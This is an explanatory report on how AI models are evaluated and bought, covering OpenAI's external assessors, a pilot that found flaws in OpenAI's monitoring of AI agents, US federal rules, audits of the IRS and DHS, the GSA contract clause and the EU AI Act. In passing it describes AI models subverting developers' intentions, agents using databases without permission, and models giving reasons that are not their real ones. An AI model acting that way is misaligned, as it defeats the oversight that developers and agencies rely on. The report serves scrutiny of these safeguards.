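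In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

Apollo's task is the closest to a search for hidden objectives. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six has four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will see selected training data, versions of the models saved during training and records of flagged behaviour. With this material, an auditor can look for the cause of an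 objective as well as the behaviour it produces, which a buyer with black-box access cannot do.

The arrangement still leaves OpenAI considerable control. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow remits and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

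An earlier pilot shows how much publication terms matter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer and found several flaws in its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted and had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

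An agency can use such reports as evidence about a developer, but it needs to check whether they cover the version it is buying and whether redactions affected their conclusions. METR's report on the four companies states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

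## United States federal rules: risk checks for high-impact AI and contract terms on model behaviour

An agency has to check how a model behaves in the agency's own work, even if outside evaluators have studied it. American federal agencies do this under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets out checks for the uses of AI that could do people most harm. A second memorandum, M-26-04, covers the behaviour agencies should require of the language models they buy.

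M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that this did not address what agencies had done under the order. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new rules as similar to the old ones but more flexible, leaving more to each agency. The government argues that heavy procedure had kept useful tools out of public service. In a statement published with the new policies (White House, 2025), federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the adoption of AI.

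### Which uses count as high-impact

The checks apply only to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. OMB wrote "a" rather than "the", so a decision can have several principal bases. OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. It does not explain how to measure whether an output influences a decision enough to be a principal basis.

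An experiment could measure how much a tool's output affects decisions. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 100 applications. Officials who see the recommendation reject 60 of them, while similar officials who judge the same files without it reject 35. The output changed at least 25 decisions, whatever reasons the officials wrote down. The agency would still have to decide whether 25 in 100 makes the output a principal basis, and two agencies could disagree in good faith.

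OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding on federal benefits, detecting attempted fraud against government services, assessing the risk posed by people who seek asylum or a visa, and hiring. The list is loosely drafted. Its opening sentence applies the presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency could argue that the presumption never applied because its AI was not a principal basis. In the federal hiring memo, Kupor more sensibly treats every listed use as high-impact until an official rebuts the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

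This test is hard to apply to flags. A flag on a benefit claim does not decide whether the agency pays, but it does determine which claimants must wait and produce documents, and OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, classes some models that only help select its workload as high-impact. Kupor reads the definition more narrowly for résumé screening that an official independently reviews.

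M-25-21 does not cover fixed-rule systems, because OMB excludes software whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". OMB considers no system too simple to count as AI, so a statistical formula with two variables qualifies, but a program with thousands of hand-written rules does not. M-25-21 would therefore require none of these checks for an American copy of Robodebt.

### Seven checks and three ways round them

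OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They name the right subjects but contain no numbers.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What OMB leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and plan for the risks | Number of cases and acceptable error rate |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data quality, effects on rights, costs and dates for reassessment; obtain an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | How large a risk an official may accept |
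| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its use | Frequency and sample size |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the particular system's output | What counts as competent |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm | Whether a person sees each case first |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether the person learns that AI was involved |
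| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use the comments | How much weight they carry |

An agency could run 30 test cases, see no failures and report that it had tested the system. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10%. The agency would still have met the same requirement as one that ran 3,000 cases.

An agency with only black-box access can query the service directly or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second option is weaker because the vendor sees the test data and controls the results it returns. OMB's procurement advice addresses part of this problem by recommending checks that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

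The right of appeal also has a gap, because OMB does not require agencies to tell people when AI contributed to an ordinary decision about them. It mentions such notice only for pilots, where people should be able to opt in or out "when possible". Someone who doesn't know that a model summarised their file can appeal the decision but is unlikely to ask for the summary. OMB also states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person could not sue solely because an agency skipped the impact assessment.

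An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in three ways. It can determine that a listed use is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver with its justification, but does not require this for pilots.

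Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Enforcement depends largely on the agency's chief AI officer, whose duties also include promoting the adoption of AI. IRS policy allows one official to override a claim that a use is not high-impact, and to let a pilot proceed without some of the practices. That official can restrain colleagues, but no comparable check applies if the official is too eager to adopt AI.

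### Tax models: missing records and missing tests

The IRS had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on five high-impact uses that were already helping to select the agency's workload. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the current rules, M-25-21.

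The inspector general also looked for records of how staff had tested the data, and found documents describing the procedures for one of the five uses. Three uses had an impact assessment, so at least two of those lacked testing documents. A completed assessment is evidence that someone considered the risks, but it can't replace test results.

IRS managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they had checked the data and judged it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that their managers agreed better records would improve decisions about risk but had not made documentation a priority. They also said that the Treasury Department had given them no guidance on implementing M-25-21 by July 2026.

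The inspector general found that documents were missing, not that tests had been skipped. If the staff's account is right, the models may work well. But an unrecorded test gives little assurance to anyone who was not there. If a checker had recorded comparing 300 randomly chosen records with the original tax returns and finding no mismatch, a reader could put a limit on the error rate. No one can do that from a recollection that the data looked fine, and a successor cannot repeat the check after an update to see whether anything has changed.

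The source of the models' data is another reason to want those records. The five models draw on the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, whose internal web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Choosing which taxpayers to look at more closely seems to be such a decision. The warning doesn't prove that the data are wrong, but it makes an undocumented assurance that checks were done less satisfying.

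The IRS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data checks on 13 July and would complete the impact assessments for high-impact uses already in service by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. M-25-21 required the agency to stop any non-compliant function in the meantime, which is OMB's strongest sanction, but the IRS does not appear to have switched off any of the five.

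Outsiders could hardly have noticed the problem from the public inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either research and development projects or too sensitive to report publicly.

### Homeland Security's revised inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact AI uses. It published an updated inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version and found changes in both directions.

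| Tool | Change | What DHS published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller identity app (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact to not high-impact | No reason; earlier entries on risk management deleted |
| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact to not high-impact | Output is not a principal basis for any decision |
| Licence plate capture (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | In operation to pilot | No reason; entries on safeguards deleted |
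| Interview translation (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) | Not yet in use to in use since June 2025 | Vendor, risks and safeguards |
| "Answer Engine" for screening (Transportation Security Administration) | Raised to high-impact | Safeguards, but appeal marked "not applicable" |

The first and third rows probably mean different things, although they look alike. Customs and Border Protection had filled in the fields on risk management before it deleted them. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The checks may well exist and may even continue. For the licence plate tool, every deleted field had read "in-progress", so the immigration agency may never have finished the checks. It also relabelled the tool a pilot, a category exempt from most of the checks, though the tool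 had been operational since September 2025.

OMB requires a public justification for each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, so the unexplained downgrade appears to break the rule unless DHS has published its reasons elsewhere. DHS did publish an explanation for the consular database, which it describes as an advanced search function for data on visa applicants. But officers use the tool with facial recognition to detect fraud, and an officer who learns that an applicant's face matches a file under another name is unlikely to ignore it. Whether such a match is a principal basis for refusing a visa depends on how officers act on it, which a description of the software can't establish.

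Immigration officers had used the translation tool in interviews, a high-impact use, for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. Bowman nevertheless praised the new entry as a good disclosure. Like an error in a British asylum transcript, a translation error matters because anyone who later checks the decision against the record will find that the two agree.

DHS also retired several tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since February 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on the likelihood that they would abscond while their cases were pending. Another screened résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. The deadline may have prompted these retirements, as OMB intended, but the timing alone isn't proof. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped the agency as it had hoped.

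DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened between April and July with the uses that previously had no information on risk management. The inventory doesn't show this, because it records what an agency had put in place by the day of publication but not when.

### Desired behaviour as a contract term

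While M-25-21 regulates how agencies use AI, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, concerns how the language models they buy should behave. It implements President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and amounts to a very short specification with two principles.

Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and not slant its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

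The word "intentionally" makes the last requirement difficult to test. A tester can show that answers lean one way, but the lean may be an unintended result of the text the model learned from. The exception for visible judgments is easier to apply. A developer could instruct a model to take a conservative or progressive outlook and still comply by showing the user that instruction.

Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints about outputs that violate the principles, and a summary document or "card" on the model, system or data. A typical card outlines the training, known risks and test scores of the model. For riskier or public-facing uses, an agency can also ask about the standing instructions given to the model, its content filters, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.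 OMB advises against compelling vendors to hand over model weights, so agencies would normally be unable to run the white-box audits described for hidden objectives.

By 11 March 2026 agencies had to give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. New contracts must treat compliance with the principles as material to payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. OMB wants agencies to add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

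### What one question about food stamps would take to score

OMB mentions one test of neutrality, comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask the model 200 times for a short case in favour of requiring adults to work to receive food stamps and 200 times for a short case against, keeping the rest of the wording the same.

The model adds a warning that the evidence is disputed to 60 of the cases in favour and 40 of the cases against. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the true gap is probably between 2 and 18, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may not be due to bias either, because the cases in favour may have made more claims about employment, or more doubtful ones. Someone who knows the research would have to read the answers and decide which warnings were justified. If one side's factual claims really are weaker, a truth-seeking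 model should add more warnings to that side, and treating both sides identically would be a fault.

The question also has a part that research cannot settle, because people disagree about what the state owes someone who could work but doesn't. For that part, the tester has to ask readers whether a balanced-looking answer leans left or right. Suppose they score it from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). Democrats find it slightly conservative and give it +0.6 on average, while Republicans find it slightly progressive and give it −0.4. A panel with equal numbers of each would score the answer at +0.1, but a panel that was 70% Republican would score the same answer at −0.1, so the direction of the measured lean depends on who is on the panel.

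A test on one topic reveals little about a model as a whole. A model could favour one party on food stamps and the other on voting rules, and a simple average would hide both biases. Testers could still fairly compare two models, or two versions of one model, if they fixed the topics, the panel and the acceptable gap in advance. OMB has made none of those choices, so there is not yet a pass-or-fail standard for whether a model is "neutral".

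### Vendors' tests and the government's own

M-26-04 leaves most of the measuring to model vendors. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance relatively limited because it requires vendors to supply information about how a model is built, trained and modified, rather than banning particular models. A vendor that picks the topics, wording and scoring for its own bias test can probably find a version that its model passes.

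There are practical reasons for this approach. Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about the training. Demanding more technical detail could also drive away developers who want to keep it confidential. Most large developers already publish cards. An agency can also run its own prompts through an ordinary interface, and M-25-21 already requires it to do some testing for high-impact uses.

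The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has moved towards testing by the government. It published a draft contract clause in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly, but not a contractor's own back-office use.

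The June draft still contained the "unbiased AI principles". In August EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy groups asked GSA to remove them. They argued that nobody had explained how developers should implement or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", and that the draft let the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks. An administration could then use the threat of losing a contract to press developers to change their models to suit its politics.

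GSA dropped most of that language. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This is more realistic, since no developer can guarantee every output. But it also gives the agency less recourse, because a contractor can make reasonable efforts and still deliver a model that misstates the rules on benefits.

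The part of EPIC's objection about benchmarks still applies. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and may suspend use of a model at any time. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

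Vendors who test their own models can make the results look better than they are, but a government that tests against an undefined standard can misuse the test politically by failing models whose answers it dislikes. A published method, applied by testers independent of vendors and government, would largely address both problems. The exact questions would have to stay secret and change regularly, or developers would train on them.

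Other terms in the clause are more useful against the failures that researchers have found in agents. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that works through intermediate steps must give the government an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. The clause does not ask for an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. This limit is sensible because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and a log can still show that an agent queried a database it had no permission to use. Contractors must also report a material violation within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it, so a contractor that never looks for violations will have few to report.

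By early December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly reported a violation of the M-26-04 principles or ended a contract because of one. The models may comply, staff may not be reporting what they see, or agencies may be settling complaints with vendors in private. A lack of user reports is weak evidence of compliance, since British asylum caseworkers reported far fewer faulty summaries than specialists found in a sample. Users probably report slanted answers even less often, since those who share the slant won't notice it.

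### When the government changes

Both memoranda come from the executive branch, so an election can change what counts as intended behaviour. A new president can revoke the order behind M-26-04, and a new OMB director can replace either memorandum, as happened to the Biden-era predecessor of M-25-21. A model that one administration accepts as neutral could fail under the next without any change to its weights. To some extent this is normal in a democracy, since voters choose governments to change policy. It becomes dangerous when officials use procedures that look lawful to pursue an end that the law does not allow.

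Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that checks on AI can make it easier for a later government to avoid scrutiny. A language model's output is uncertain, so an agency that wants to use it in legal decisions has to add thresholds, standard criteria and records. These create a stable boundary between what passes review and what triggers a query, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface". An honest government uses this boundary to catch mistakes, but its successor can study it from the inside to learn what will pass unnoticed.

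Suppose an agency's system automatically flags any new eligibility rule that would put one group's approval rate below 80% of another's. A later official wants to pay that group less. The official's first draft gives a ratio of 0.62, and the system flags it. The third draft gives 0.74, and the sixth gives 0.81 and passes, with a complete file showing that the agency followed its procedure. Before language models, the official would have had to persuade many caseworkers to interpret the rules selectively, and some might have refused or called a journalist. A language model can apply the new rule to every case and draft a plausible justification for each decision.

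In Peterson's formal model, once the checks deter blatant violations, reforms that make procedures both easier to audit and more uniform can increase the overall danger, because they also make the boundary easier to learn. Later governments may then find the system hard to undo because their offices have come to depend on it. Peterson wants agencies to keep auditing, which is often necessary to restrain officials, but to judge a safeguard partly by what a hostile successor could learn from it.

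This argument is theoretical and does not show that any government has behaved this way. Much depends on whether insiders can keep trying without penalty. If the system logs every draft and an outside auditor can read the log, the sequence 0.62, 0.74, 0.81 is evidence of what the official was trying to do. Limiting the number of attempts would also help, as would having people review a random selection of cases that passed. But logs protect people only if officials who might be embarrassed by the entries can't remove them, and DHS was able to delete entries on safeguards from its inventory without giving a reason.

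The argument also bears on Caputo's suggestion that verified alignment could replace some administrative procedure, because a successor would inherit both the obedient model and the reduced procedure. It also complicates the criticism of GSA's clause. An administration can't easily rehearse against a vague standard, but it can use one to punish models it dislikes. A precise standard restrains the administration but also lets it see exactly where the limits are. Precision is probably still better for contract terms, because developers can't build to a standard that nobody has stated, but some unpredictability is worth keeping in checks on officials' own conduct.

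### Comparison with the European Union

The European Union's rules are in legislation, the AI Act of 2024, which a new government cannot replace with a memorandum. The Act's list of high-risk uses overlaps with OMB's and includes benefits, hiring and asylum. Before a public body first uses a system for one of these purposes, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the regulator of the results. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong.

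The Act also gives individuals rights, which M-25-21 expressly does not. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An asylum applicant who could use this right would at least learn that a summary existed.

European agencies will also find it harder to exempt a system from the high-risk category. A listed system can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, a condition that resembles OMB's "principal basis" test, but systems that profile individuals do not qualify. A tool that scores job applicants would therefore probably remain high-risk even if an official read every application, whereas Kupor's interpretation would usually exempt it.

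The American rules currently have an earlier deadline than the EU's. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a European benefits agency can use a model to select claims without doing the AI Act's impact assessment. US federal agencies have had to assess such uses since April 2026, although the IRS missed that deadline and kept using its models.
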